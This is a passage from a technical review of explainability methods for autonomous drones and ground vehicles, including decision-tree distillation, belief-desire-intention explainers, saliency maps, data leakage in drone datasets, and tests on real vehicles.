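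A decision tree can also be trained directly, without first training a neural network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) does this with reinforcement learning, which avoids the information loss that comes from converting a network into a tree. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that such trees average only 50.5 nodes after pruning, but cautions that the method may not be ideal for environments that model physical relationships. That is a serious restriction for drones and ground vehicles, whose motion depends on such relationships.

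### How much of a tree a person can read

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied a task closer to drone operations. Teams of simulated drones, five in the main experiment, move around a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages and try to reach three fixed targets. The researchers distilled each drone's network into a decision tree and measured how often the tree and the network chose the same action in new states. Agreement was 91.2% for a tree ten tests deep, 97.9% for a depth of 15 and 98.3% for a depth of 20. Going from 15 to 20 raised agreement by 0.4 percentage points and increased the total number of tests in the tree from about 1,800 to about 4,200.

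An engineer who wants to know why a drone moved left can follow a single path of at most 15 tests through the 15-deep tree, which gives a usable local explanation. A global explanation would require reading all 1,800 tests and tracking how they interact. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about VIPER, that anyone can trace the tests behind a particular action but no one can work through a deep tree unaided. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the 8 to 15 nodes on paths that lead toward collisions.

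Software can easily analyze a tree of this size. Bastani and colleagues checked how far the inputs to their Pong tree could change before its action changed, which took under three seconds per state. The same check on a comparable neural network took 12 to 649 seconds for four states and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

Bastani and colleagues also checked a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the paddle must never miss it. The tree had a perfect score in 50 test games, but the checker found a case in which the ball starts near the edge and the paddle oscillates and may miss it. From that case, they identified a region where the tree's action was clearly poor, and they added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. The checker then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not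 have this flaw, so distillation may have introduced it, but they could not tell whether the network had other flaws.

Ground robots can benefit from the same kind of repair. In *MSVIPER*, Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022) distilled robot navigation policies into decision trees and then edited the trees, without retraining, to reduce problems such as freezing in place.

Whether a proof about a tree applies to the vehicle depends on which model is in control. Bastani and colleagues meant their tree to replace the network. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, the tree serves only as a surrogate from which to describe the agent's behavior. Farooq and Iqbal also leave the networks in control and use the trees to make claims about them. Their analysis gave a collision probability of 0.3% for a team of five, below their limit of 1%. To carry this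 over to the networks, they derived a worst-case bound:

$$p_{\text{network}}\le p_{\text{tree}}+H\varepsilon$$

*H* is the number of steps in a run, and *ε* is the share of states in which the tree and the network disagree. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this guarantees nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. They instead ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and measured a collision rate of 0.2%. This is useful evidence, but it comes from testing rather than from the proof. This collision rate also assumes that the drones start at random positions, and the researchers warn that clustered starts could produce different results.

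### Agents that record beliefs, goals and plans

A tree lists the tests that led to an action but not the vehicle's goal. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores both beliefs and goals. Its beliefs are logical statements that software derives from sensor data, such as "there is an obstacle between A and B". Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Programmers write a set of plans in advance, and the agent selects one that fits its beliefs and follows it until new information triggers another. *Towards Explainability for a Civilian UAV Fleet Management using an Agent-based Approach* (2019) uses this model for a fleet of drones specifically to support explanation.

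*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that sends all of a robot's information through one central component. This component contains a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent and a separate program, the Explainer, which stores the sensor data, the resulting beliefs, and the event that triggered each plan. The paper's example is a wheeled rover in a nuclear waste store. The rover patrols waypoints, takes a radiation reading at each, and must keep a set distance from the waste drums.

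On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, the rover changes course and goes to C. The trace of that decision would contain roughly these entries:

1. Goal: take a radiation reading at each waypoint.
2. Current plan: drive from A to B.
3. Sensor data: an object ahead.
4. New belief: there is an obstacle between A and B.
5. Safety rule: do not collide with obstacles.
6. Change of plan: abandon B and drive to C.

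The operator asks why the rover went to C instead of B. The Explainer starts from the change of plan and works backwards to the belief that triggered it, the sensor data behind that belief, and the rule that made the obstacle relevant. It reports that the sensors indicate an obstacle between A and B, and that the rover is not supposed to collide with obstacles. This explains why the rover abandoned B but not why it chose C over another waypoint, D. To explain that, the Explainer would also have to report the condition that selected C.

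The design also covers questions about actions the rover hasn't taken. A nuclear inspector might ask why it can't go to waypoint X. The Explainer passes the instruction to the agent as a dry run, finds which condition blocks it, and reports that X is closer to a drum than the rules allow. An inspector could check a list of safety rules this way before the rover moved. So far this is a proposal with worked examples. Luckcuck and colleagues leave the implementation to future work and note that the dry run would probably require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle.

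### What a proof about beliefs covers

BDI agents also suit formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish that software has a stated property. Luckcuck and colleagues point to AJPF, a model checker for agents written in the GWENDOLEN language. A model checker works through every possible run of the program within its model of the environment, whereas testing tries only some of the situations the program might face. AJPF analyzes the same code the agent will run, and it doesn't slow the robot down because the analysis is done in advance.

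For the rover, engineers might prove the following, where □ means "at all times" and **B** means "the agent believes":

$$\Box\,(\mathbf{B}\,\text{obstacle}\rightarrow\neg\,\text{drive ahead})$$

In words, the agent never chooses to drive ahead while it believes there is an obstacle. What the operator of the waste store wants is a different statement:

$$\Box\,(\text{obstacle}\rightarrow\neg\,\text{drive ahead})$$

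To get from one to the other, engineers need a further premise, that whenever there is an obstacle the agent believes there is one:

$$\Box\,(\text{obstacle}\rightarrow\mathbf{B}\,\text{obstacle})$$

That premise is about the camera, the lidar and the software that interprets them, so checking the agent's program cannot establish it. If the detector misses one drum in a thousand, the premise is false, even though the proof about the agent is still correct. Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of proving that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. A rover whose position estimate has drifted by three meters could satisfy that property while in the wrong place.

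A proof of this kind is still useful because it rules out bad choices made on correct information, so engineers can concentrate their testing on the sensors.

### Whether readable models should replace black boxes

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that engineers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes uses and build readable models instead. A post-hoc explanation that matched a network in every case could replace the network, and any other is sometimes wrong in ways a user can't easily detect. Farooq and Iqbal's trees disagree with the networks in about 2% of states, or about four decisions per drone in a 200-step run. AIhub's *making decision trees accurate again explaining what explainable ai did not* (2020) adds that saliency maps deal with the input and neglect how the model makes its decision.

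Some of the simulation results support this view. A tree with three nodes can balance a pole, and on a simulated lunar landing task the tree in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* averaged 233 points, compared with 149 for its network, although scores varied widely. The repaired Pong tree is perhaps the best argument, because the researchers could fix a fault by hand and then prove that it was gone, which a heat map would not have let them do. The same approach should work for mission decisions such as whether to turn back or which route to take, because these depend on a few quantities that already have names, like battery charge, wind and distance to restricted airspace.

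Cantero and colleagues warn, however, that making a model easier to understand can reduce its precision, possibly making it unusable in critical settings. The half-cheetah results suggest that this loss of precision does occur in continuous movement.

Perception is a bigger obstacle, because the readable models described here do not work directly on raw images. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree received the ball's position and velocity as numbers, while the network it imitated worked from the screen. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most verification needs a model of the world in such terms anyway. But a real vehicle has to compute such numbers from camera images and laser scans, and recognizing cables, vegetation or soft ground in that data still takes a large network. Farooq and Iqbal's trees also depended heavily on prepared inputs. When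 the trees received only the 14 raw numbers each drone observes, their agreement with the network fell from 97.9% to 78.2%.

Distilling an image-based policy into a decision tree does not by itself make it readable. Qian and colleagues used a neural network to compress four 84-by-84 game frames, over 28,000 numbers, into 16 features, and then fitted a tree to those features. A reader cannot interpret a test such as "Is feature 7 above 0.4?" without first working out what feature 7 responds to.

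A readable planner can therefore faithfully explain a decision based on a perception error. If the delivery drone that mistook glare for a cable had the rule "if there is a cable within 40 meters, pass to the left", its trace would accurately record the supposed cable, the rule and the left turn. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the operator an image of the perceived obstacle along with the answer, which would help here. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) included scenarios in which drones presented information as if they had misread their surroundings, because operators will have to deal with such errors.

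The case for readable models is therefore strong for the planner, which chooses between maneuvers, but much weaker for the detector, which interprets images. Replacing only the planner with a readable model still narrows the search for the cause of a failure, because an engineer can read the planner's rules and check whether they caused it. The detector still needs post-hoc methods and extensive testing of its own.

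Missed obstacles are harder to deal with than false ones. A falsely detected cable leaves an entry that someone can compare with the video. If the detector misses a real cable, the controller forms no belief and applies no rule, so the drone flies straight on and the operator has no unexpected turn to ask about.

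## Studies on recorded images, terrain scans and telemetry

In the studies below, researchers ran models on stored data from cameras, radars, lidars and flight logs, and no vehicle acted on the results. With recorded images, someone can mark every cable and compare the marks with the output of a drone's detector to find the cables it missed.

### Two ways to make a saliency map

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, a common type of image network. The layers of such a network turn an image into activation maps, the coarse grids that He and colleagues also used to explain their drone. To explain why a network labeled an image "cable", an engineer does the following:

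1. Run the image through the network. Keep the score for "cable" and the activation maps from the last convolutional layer.
2. For every cell of every map, compute the gradient, the effect of a slight rise in that cell's value on the cable score.
3. Average the gradients over each map to get the map's weight.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
5. Set negative values to zero, so that only regions in favor of "cable" remain, and stretch the grid to the size of the image.

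With *A^k* for map *k*, *y* for the score and *Z* for the number of cells in a map, the weights and the finished saliency map *L* are

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Suppose one map responds to thin bright lines and has a weight of 0.8, and another responds to leaves and has a weight of −0.3. A cell with the value 5 in the line map and 2 in the leaf map gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 = 3.4. The calculation is fast because it takes only one pass forward through the network and one partway back. But the result is coarse. In VGG-16, a standard image network, the last maps are usually 14 by 14 cells, and a person photographed from high altitude may fill less than one cell.

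Masking methods don't need access to the inside of the network. They hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Object detectors complicate this, because a detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position and class scores, and the whole list can change when part of the image disappears. A method called D-RISE handles the problem this way:

1. Choose the box to explain, such as the "cable" box around a streak of glare.
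2. Create several thousand random masks, each of which hides part of the image.
3. Run the detector on every masked image.
4. In each new list, find the box most like the original. Score the match by multiplying the overlap of the two boxes by the similarity of their class scores, and by the detector's confidence that the box contains an object, if it reports one.
5. Average the masks, weighted by these scores. Pixels that were usually visible when the box survived come out bright.

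If a mask leaves the glare visible, the detector might return a box with an overlap of 0.8 and a class similarity of 0.9, which are multiplied to give the mask a weight of 0.72. If the mask hides the glare and the detector no longer returns the box, the weight is zero. With 5,000 masks, a detector that processes 30 images a second needs almost three minutes to explain one box, which is acceptable for an investigator but too slow for an operator in the middle of a mission.

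An engineer can also draw a box around an object the detector missed and use that box as the target in step 4. This works only if the detector produces weak candidates near the object. If it produces none, every mask scores zero and the map is blank.

With either method, a deletion test can check whether the bright regions drove the output. The test hides those regions and measures how the output changes.

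### People missing from search-and-rescue images

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) measured how often detectors miss people in search-and-rescue drone images. They did not apply an explanation method, but their results show what one would have to explain. They added nine simulated effects, such as smoke, rain, floodwater and low light, each at three strengths, to two public datasets, HERIDAL (wilderness photographed from high altitude) and SARD (lower-altitude video of actors playing lost or injured people). They then ran three detectors of different designs, each with the confidence threshold that had worked best for it on clear images, as on a real mission.

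On SARD, rain reduced the detectors' recall (the share of people they find) by at most 11%. The strongest low-light setting, which cuts the light to 4.5% and corresponds to dim dusk, reduced recall to zero for all three detectors on both datasets. On 300 real night images from drones, only 2 of 759 people were found.

At full strength, simulated smoke and dust lowered image contrast almost equally, yet one detector found 39% of the people on SARD under one of them and 6% under the other. The smoke is gray, while the dust is brown and adds coarse grain, so color or grain may matter more than contrast. An explanation method could help separate these factors.

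When a detector did find someone, its box usually stayed on the person, so saliency maps of those detections might look reassuring while the detector missed most of the people in the scene. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a frame with a missed person looks the same to the operator as a frame with nobody in it.

*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) likewise concludes that color detection rarely finds a still or partly hidden person, and that benchmark scores do not carry over to the field. On images it cites from a real police search over forest, anomaly detectors reached a precision below 3.5%, meaning that more than 96 of every 100 alarms were false.

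### Radar classifiers that rely on the background

A classifier can also give the right answer for a bad reason. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path, so it works at night and through cloud, and armed forces want software to identify vehicles in these images. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) measured how much six networks relied on the vehicle itself.

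The study divided each test image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter, which is the echo from the surrounding ground. The outlines came from SARBake, a companion to MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. The researchers then computed a Shapley value for each part to measure how much it contributed to the network's confidence. With three parts, there are only eight combinations to compute. They repeated the analysis after training the networks to produce similar internal features for a vehicle regardless of the surrounding clutter.

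| Network | Vehicle, before | Clutter, before | Vehicle, after | Clutter, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 53.8% | 24.0% | 68.3% | 6.0% |
| AM-CNN | 42.3% | 27.8% | 73.4% | 6.5% |
| MVGGNet | 39.9% | 32.8% | 59.3% | 6.7% |
| ResNet18 | 39.0% | 30.4% | 68.8% | 4.7% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 32.1% | 34.8% | 56.3% | 8.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 36.1% | 44.0% | 56.5% | 8.6% |

Before the new training, the ground contributed more than the vehicle to the classification in two of the six networks. If each type of vehicle had its own site, and that site was the same in the training and test images, a network could identify the vehicle from the ground and still get a high test score. It could then fail when the same type of vehicle appeared at a different site.

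The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the two networks. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) put the clutter share at 55.71% for MVGGNet, against 32.8% in the table, and at 27.69% for A-ConvNet. It used training images and split them into only two regions, so the shadow may have counted as clutter, and it describes its figures as a rough estimate. Both studies found that MVGGNet, by far the larger network, relied more on the background.

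In a radar image, a region hidden by setting its pixels to zero would turn black and look like shadow. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) therefore fills hidden regions with weak random noise. The total contribution still varies with the filling, so the paper reports each region's contribution as a share of that total.

These measurements worked well partly because the researchers had named the regions in advance. A reader can understand and act on "Clutter, 44%", but with an ordinary heat map the viewer has to decide what the bright patch contains.

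### Heat maps and the terms an analyst uses

*User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents* (Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues, 2022) examines that problem at the defense contractor Raytheon. The intended user is a military analyst who must confirm or reject targets that software has picked out of a large volume of imagery. The analyst thinks in terms such as the number of engines or the type of wing, but masking and Shapley methods return the pixels that mattered. The analyst needs to know whether the network counted engines, recognized the wing's shape or reacted to its paint, and a bright patch on the wing could mean any of these.

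The researchers built a prototype on RarePlanes, a dataset of 253 satellite scenes with about 14,700 hand-labeled aircraft. They assumed that the target-recognition software was a black box, perhaps from an outside vendor, so Grad-CAM had no access to its gradients. They therefore trained a second network, adapted from VGG-16, to count engines, and applied Grad-CAM to that network. In the better examples, the heatmaps highlighted the wings, tail and engines. In others, they highlighted a single wing, irrelevant objects, or the edge of the image with almost no aircraft in it. A similar network for counting tail fins did not seem to work properly.

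According to the description of its training, the prototype's second network learned from the dataset's own labels. If so, its heat maps show how that network counts engines, which may not be how the vendor's software counts them. The paper does not report how often the two agree.

Concept-based methods try to explain a network's output in the analyst's terms. For TCAV, a person collects example images of a concept, such as swept wings, and images without it. An algorithm finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two groups, then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a class such as "fighter". Stramandinoli and colleagues object that someone has to label the examples and may choose the wrong concepts. Newer methods find concepts automatically, but people may not recognize them. The researchers suggest connecting networks to stores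 of written knowledge, but a human expert still has to choose the relevant facts.

### Terrain scores from readable curves

Terrain is easier to describe in familiar terms, such as height, slope and roughness. *TravKAN* (Fusaro, Mosco et al., 2026) uses such quantities to estimate whether a ground vehicle can drive over each patch of ground in a lidar scan. It divides the ground into cells that grow larger with distance and describes each cell by 29 numbers, including the average height, the spread of heights and the strength of the returned light. The total rises to 36 if the lidar also measures reflectivity.

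An ordinary neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a standard curve. TravKAN is a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns a separate curve for every connection and adds up their outputs:

$$z_j=\sum_i \phi_{ij}(a_{ij}x_i+b_{ij})$$

Here *x* is an input, *a* and *b* scale and shift it, and *φ* is the learned curve. Because each curve has one input and one output, an engineer can plot it. Suppose the curve for height spread gives 0 at 10 cm and −3 at 30 cm, and the curve for slope gives +0.5 at 5 degrees and −2 at 25 degrees. A cell with a spread of 10 cm and a slope of 25 degrees scores 0 − 2 = −2, and the engineer can see that the slope lowered the score.

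A single layer of curves would be about as readable as a model can get, but TravKAN has two layers, with 24 intermediate sums between them. With 36 inputs, that makes 36 × 24 + 24 × 2 = 912 curves. To make the model easier to read, Fusaro and colleagues approximate the trained curves with standard functions such as squares, exponentials and sines, and combine them into one long equation called TravKAN-Lite.

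They tested both versions on EastPark, which covers a natural park and urban areas, and on two road-driving datasets, SemanticKITTI and nuScenes. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which measure how well a model picks out drivable cells across all possible cutoffs. A perfect score is 100. The times are per scan on a desktop processor.

| Model | EastPark | SemanticKITTI | nuScenes | Time |
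|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack of linear layers (MLP) | 94.1 | 83.2 | 95.6 | 0.9 ms |
| Standard neural network (MLP++) | 95.6 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 1.4 ms |
| Transformer | 95.4 | 92.5 | 82.1 | 5.3 ms |
| Support vector machine (P-SVM) | 94.7 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 50 ms |
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 92.2 | 96.9 | 98.9 | 25 ms |
| TravKAN | 96.5 | 97.1 | 98.9 | 71 ms |
| TravKAN-Lite | 93.9 | 69.8 | 91.3 | 0.16 ms |

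TravKAN matched or beat every baseline on this measure. On balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on drivable and undrivable cells, it scored 87.8% on EastPark, 93.5% on SemanticKITTI and 95.7% on nuScenes, within 0.4 points of the best model each time. But it was the slowest model in the comparison. The equation was the fastest, but its balanced accuracy dropped to 85.6%, 86.3% and 89.4% on the same three datasets. On SemanticKITTI, that roughly doubles the error, from 6.5% to 13.7%.

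So the equation is the fast and interpretable model in the title, but the 912 curves give the best accuracy. The equation's speed advantage is also smaller than it appears, because all the models first need about 6 ms to compute their inputs. With that step included, the equation takes 6.2 ms and the standard neural network takes 7.4 ms. The neural network is also more accurate on all three datasets, so whether the equation is worth choosing depends on whether people can use it.

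Fusaro and colleagues learned from the EastPark equation that its largest coefficients belong to height statistics and to the average strength of the returned light. However, when they retrained the full model without measurements of returned light or reflectivity, its precision-recall score fell only from 96.5 to 96.4. A large coefficient evidently doesn't mean that the vehicle needs that measurement, because a retrained model can get nearly the same information from other measurements. The height terms also overlap, since the variance of the heights is the square of their standard deviation, so one can learn little about the terrain from how the equation divides weight between them.

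### Faults, intrusions and leaked answers

Telemetry is the stream of measurements a vehicle logs or transmits, such as speed, tilt and motor commands. Vehicle faults can be hard to spot in telemetry because the autopilot compensates for them. If one control surface sticks, the autopilot may use the others to hold the aircraft level, so the tilt looks normal and only the commands look abnormal.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TGTV*, detect such faults in ALFA, a public dataset of fixed-wing drone flights. Their networks score short windows of telemetry for anomalies. A Shapley method then picks out the sensors and time intervals that contributed most to the score, and a language model writes a diagnosis that must cite numbered items of this evidence. The system found 90.2% of the anomalous windows, with an F1 score of 0.920 (F1 combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms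 that are correct, and 1 is perfect). For diagnoses of whole flights, F1 was 0.944. These scores measure detection and diagnosis, not whether the Shapley method highlighted the right sensors.

Wang and colleagues tested the model on whole flights left out of training. Many studies instead cut recordings into short pieces and divide them at random between training and testing. Neighboring pieces of one flight are nearly identical, so the model can score well by recognizing the flight. This is data leakage, in which training gives the model information about the test answers that it would not have in real use.

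Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, measured how the method of splitting data affects the scores of software that identifies drones by their radio signals. The software had to tell two drone models apart, using four independent recordings of each. The average F1 was 0.74 when pieces of the recordings were split at random between training and testing, but 0.46, no better than guessing, when whole recordings were held out for testing.

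Shulman also explains when to expect this. When the number of features exceeds about twice the number of recordings per class, even a simple linear classifier can almost always memorize which recording belongs to which class from background noise alone. In a synthetic test with 8 recordings per class and 20 features, random division produced scores of up to 100%, although no method could legitimately exceed about 65% accuracy.

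Explanations can expose leakage if someone reads them skeptically. Hossain, Ishtiaq and Islam (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Ensemble-Based Machine Learning Approaches with Explainable AI*, trained classifiers to recognize nine kinds of cyberattack in drone network traffic. Their best model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), reached an F1 of 0.9998. The forest's own importance scores ranked the timestamp first, and SHAP also placed it among the most influential features for every class.

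The researchers take this as a sign that attacks disturb the timing of traffic, but the model may simply have learned when each type of traffic was recorded. The labels came from folders, each holding one type of traffic. If someone recorded the replay attacks between two and three in the afternoon, the rule "after two o'clock means replay attack" would be almost perfect on this dataset and useless the next day. Features such as the duration of a connection could plausibly reflect an attack, unlike the time of day when a researcher recorded it.

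The evidence suggests leakage but does not prove it. Shuffling the timestamps lowered the score by less than 0.0001, which could mean that the model barely relied on them or that other features also identified the recording. Hossain and colleagues removed other groups of features but did not report a run with only the timestamp removed, and they divided the data at random. A better test would drop the timestamp and hold out whole recording sessions.

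Row numbers can leak in the same way. In *XAI and Statistical Analysis for Reliable Intrusion Detection in the UAVIDS-2025 Dataset*, Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026) removed a column called FlowID, which only numbers the records, because it had distorted the feature rankings in an earlier study by Islam, Ahmed and Ishtiaq. That study reported an F1 of 0.998 for a random forest. Zarkadis and Douligeris got 0.941 with a random forest and 0.950 with their best model. They also removed duplicates and closely correlated features, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to FlowID alone.

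Without the row number, SHAP's explanations were more useful. The model tended to confuse two attacks, "blackhole" and "wormhole", and the features that might have separated them, such as delay and the number of relays, had overlapping values. An engineer could then look for a new measurement that distinguishes the two.

As a simple precaution, *Effective Intrusion Detection for UAV Communications using Autoencoder-based Feature Extraction* (2024) removed frame numbers, network identifiers and timestamps before training.

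 That study still had 54 features left to work with.

A clean split between training and test data doesn't make the data more realistic. According to *Quantum Machine Learning for UAV Swarm Intrusion Detection* (2025), the UAVIDS-2025 traffic came from a network simulator. *AI-Enhanced Intrusion Detection for UAV Systems* (2025), a review, found that most work in the field relies on standard network datasets such as KDDCup99, and that real drone data is scarce.

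### Where stored data runs out

Stored data is useful for checking whether a model relies on shortcuts or on a particular sensor, because the tests don't put a vehicle at risk. An engineer can blank out the ground around a tank in an image, delete a column of telemetry, or retrain without the lidar's reflectivity channel. Failing such a check is a strong reason not to deploy a model, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor, because the check covers only the shortcuts someone thought to look for.

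New conditions are harder to deal with. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on mildly darkened images, which raised recall under the strongest simulated low light by 0.06 to 0.19, but the improvement did not transfer to real night images. Even an accurate explanation of the retrained detector on simulated darkness could therefore be of little use to a crew searching at night.

None of these studies tested whether an explanation helped an analyst reject a false target or a technician find a broken part. Testing this requires experiments with people, such as the 2026 comparison of conversational and dashboard explanations for drone intrusion alerts.

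Stored images also can't show what a search drone would have seen if it had descended for a closer look. For the ground vehicle, even the answers treated as correct are uncertain, because Fusaro and colleagues derived them from labels for types of surface and object, counting vegetation as undrivable. A robot might push through tall grass but sink into flat mud, and neither outcome would appear in the data until a vehicle had driven there.

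## Tests on real drones and ground vehicles

No one seems to have published a count of explainability studies that used a real vehicle. The closest is a review by Hickling and colleagues, which sorts 59 studies of explainable reinforcement learning by application, with 27 on video games and 16 on vehicle guidance. The vehicle group mixes simulated and physical drones, cars, ships and small robots, so at most 16 of the 59 studies used a real vehicle. Hickling and colleagues also note that cheap off-the-shelf drones have made real tests possible for most research teams.

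When a study does use a real vehicle, a successful run shows that the controller works in that setting, but readers can easily take it as support for the accompanying explanation too. A drone can get past a tree even if its heat map shows the wrong reason for its turn.

### Five flights past one tree

He and colleagues made the task much easier before testing their drone outdoors. The drone flew at a fixed height of 5 meters, so the network had two outputs instead of three, and they capped the forward speed at 1 m/s, slower than a normal walk. They also trained a network from scratch in another simulator, Gazebo, which ran the same PX4 software as the real drone and had trees as obstacles.

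The SHAP scores pooled over 20 simulated flights therefore describe a network that flew only in simulation, not the one that flew outdoors. The two networks may have learned similar behavior.

The outdoor course had one large tree, with the goal behind it, 35 meters from the start. The journal version, *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV autonomous path planning*, reports that four of five flights, made from two starting points, succeeded. The same network had reached the goal in 46 of 50 simulated flights. Five flights are too few to tell whether it did worse outdoors, because four successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

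In the preprint, He and colleagues report that the drone's commands oscillated in flight while it was avoiding the tree, although they had been smooth in simulation. They blame differences between simulation and reality, including in how the drone moves and in the depth images. In the journal version, they treat the oscillation as tolerable, acknowledge smaller swings in simulation, and add another cause. The camera has a limited field of view and the policy uses only the current image, so once the tree leaves the frame, the policy turns the drone back toward the goal.

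The preprint contains no explanations from these flights, yet Hickling and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the explainer had succeeded in both simulation and real-world testing. The journal version settles the point, because it includes explanations for three moments of outdoor flight:

| Time | Turn command | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | Left, 23.3 degrees per second | Image features, with the heat map on the edge of the tree |
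| 11 s | Left, 10.2 degrees per second | Image features |
| 12 s | Right | Angle to the goal, the tree having left the picture |

There is little evidence that the explanations from real flight were correct. The journal version judges them by whether they make sense and, like the preprint, reports no test that altered the inputs. The review says novices would understand the explanations, but the study did not test them on novices. Nabil Aouf is an author of both the study and the review, so the review is not an independent assessment.

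According to a figure caption, the explanation at 12 seconds includes an image feature as well as the angle to the goal, even though the tree was no longer in view. The paper shows the same reference image for its simulated and outdoor explanations, so part of the image feature's score may come from ordinary differences between simulated and real depth images, such as sensor noise. The forward speed command was 1 m/s at all three moments and in the reference case, so there was no difference for SHAP to explain.

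An engineer could still use the sequence, because it fits the suggested cause of the oscillation. The drone turned away while the tree was in view and turned back as soon as it wasn't. If this is the cause, a wider camera or a policy with a short memory should reduce the oscillation. That result would be much stronger evidence for the explanation than three plausible heat maps.

### A racing drone with readable estimates

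*SkyDreamer*, from a drone laboratory at Delft University of Technology, takes a different approach. Its designers trained a racing drone's network so that software can convert the network's internal values into quantities engineers already use, such as position in meters. The drone repeats this cycle 90 times a second:

1. A separate network called GateNet turns the camera image into a mask, a 64-by-64 black-and-white picture that marks the racing gates.
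2. A sequence model updates the network's memory, *h*, using its previous contents and the last motor commands.
3. An encoder combines *h* with the mask, the measured rotation rates and propeller speeds, and the positions of the next gates. The result is a compact code, *z*.
4. The actor, which is the part that flies the drone, turns *h* and *z* into four motor commands.
5. A decoder turns the same *h* and *z* into estimates of position, speed, tilt, camera angle and properties of the drone, such as its maximum propeller speed.

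During training, the simulator supplies the true value of each quantity, and the decoder learns to match it. This trains the network to keep the information in *h* and *z*. In flight, the true values are unavailable, and the decoder outputs the network's best estimate.

The actor and the decoder both start from *h* and *z*, but the motor commands do not pass through the decoder. In symbols, with *u* for the commands and *i* for the decoded quantities,

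$$u\sim\pi(u\mid h,z),\qquad i\sim p(i\mid h,z)$$

An accurate decoded position therefore shows that the network holds the information, but not that the actor used it. If the decoder places the drone half a meter left of a gate's center and the drone moves right, that position could explain the movement, but the actor could have responded to something else in *h*, such as the shape of the mask.

One decoded value, the drone's estimated position, does directly affect the flight. When it shows that the drone has reached a gate, the software moves on to the next gate in its plan. In one real flight the estimate never crossed the threshold for this switch, and the flight ended early. The researchers traced the fault to small estimation errors and moved the threshold to 15 centimeters before the gate. This is a rare case in which a readable internal value helped people find and fix a fault on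 a real drone.

### How accurate the estimates were

The most detailed accuracy figures come from simulation, where the true values are known. Across 20 simulated drones with different physical properties, the decoded position typically had a standard deviation of 10 to 15 centimeters and the decoded speed about 0.5 m/s. The camera angle was accurate to about one degree. Within about a second, the network produced good estimates of maximum propeller speed and thrust, but its estimates of drag were hardly better than guessing from the training range. All 20 drones had completed their flights, so the figures don't show how accurate the estimates are in the seconds before a crash.

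For some of the real flights, the researchers compared the estimates with positions from a motion-capture system, which tracks the drone with fixed external cameras. They describe a slight horizontal offset and an almost perfect match in the vertical plane of a loop. In another flight, a failing battery reduced the maximum propeller speed from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second, below the range covered in the network's training, and the decoded estimate fell with it. The drone adjusted its path and finished its laps. However, maximum propeller speed is relatively easy to estimate because the network receives the measured propeller speeds as an input.

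On small tracks, mostly within an area of 6 by 6 meters, the drone completed 75 laps in 15 flights without a crash, reaching up to 13 m/s and 6 g. That total excludes the flight that ended early. On a larger track, it completed five of six flights and reached 21 m/s. That top speed is also a decoded value, so it depends on the accuracy of the estimates the paper describes.

The drone can fly well even when the decoded values are inaccurate. Some training runs produced estimates of the drone's properties that were less accurate and could drift considerably during a flight, yet the drone flew almost as well. An engineer who trusted the estimates because the drone kept completing its laps could be badly wrong about its drag or the response of a single propeller.

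In the one crash on the larger track, the drone's camera was mounted at an angle outside the training range. A separate calibration had shown this before the flight. It would be useful to know whether the decoded camera angle also looked abnormal before the crash. If it did, software could use that estimate to ground a drone with a misaligned camera.

### What the drone's masks looked like

The masks are another signal that a person can inspect. GateNet produced nearly perfect masks of plain orange gates after training on only 200 labeled photographs. It had much more trouble with a set of dark blue and black gates with thinner frames, rounding their corners, missing parts of their edges and sometimes marking machinery in the background as a gate. The researchers deliberately left these faults in to show that the policy could cope with poor masks, and it flew 25 laps with them. But they had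 to cover one part of the room because GateNet kept mistaking it for a gate.

The masks also accounted for much of the gap between simulation and reality. The simulator drew clean gates, so the researchers trained another network on about 4,000 real and simulated masks to make the simulated ones look more like GateNet's output. They also randomly thinned the simulated masks and distorted them the way the camera distorts an image during a fast turn.

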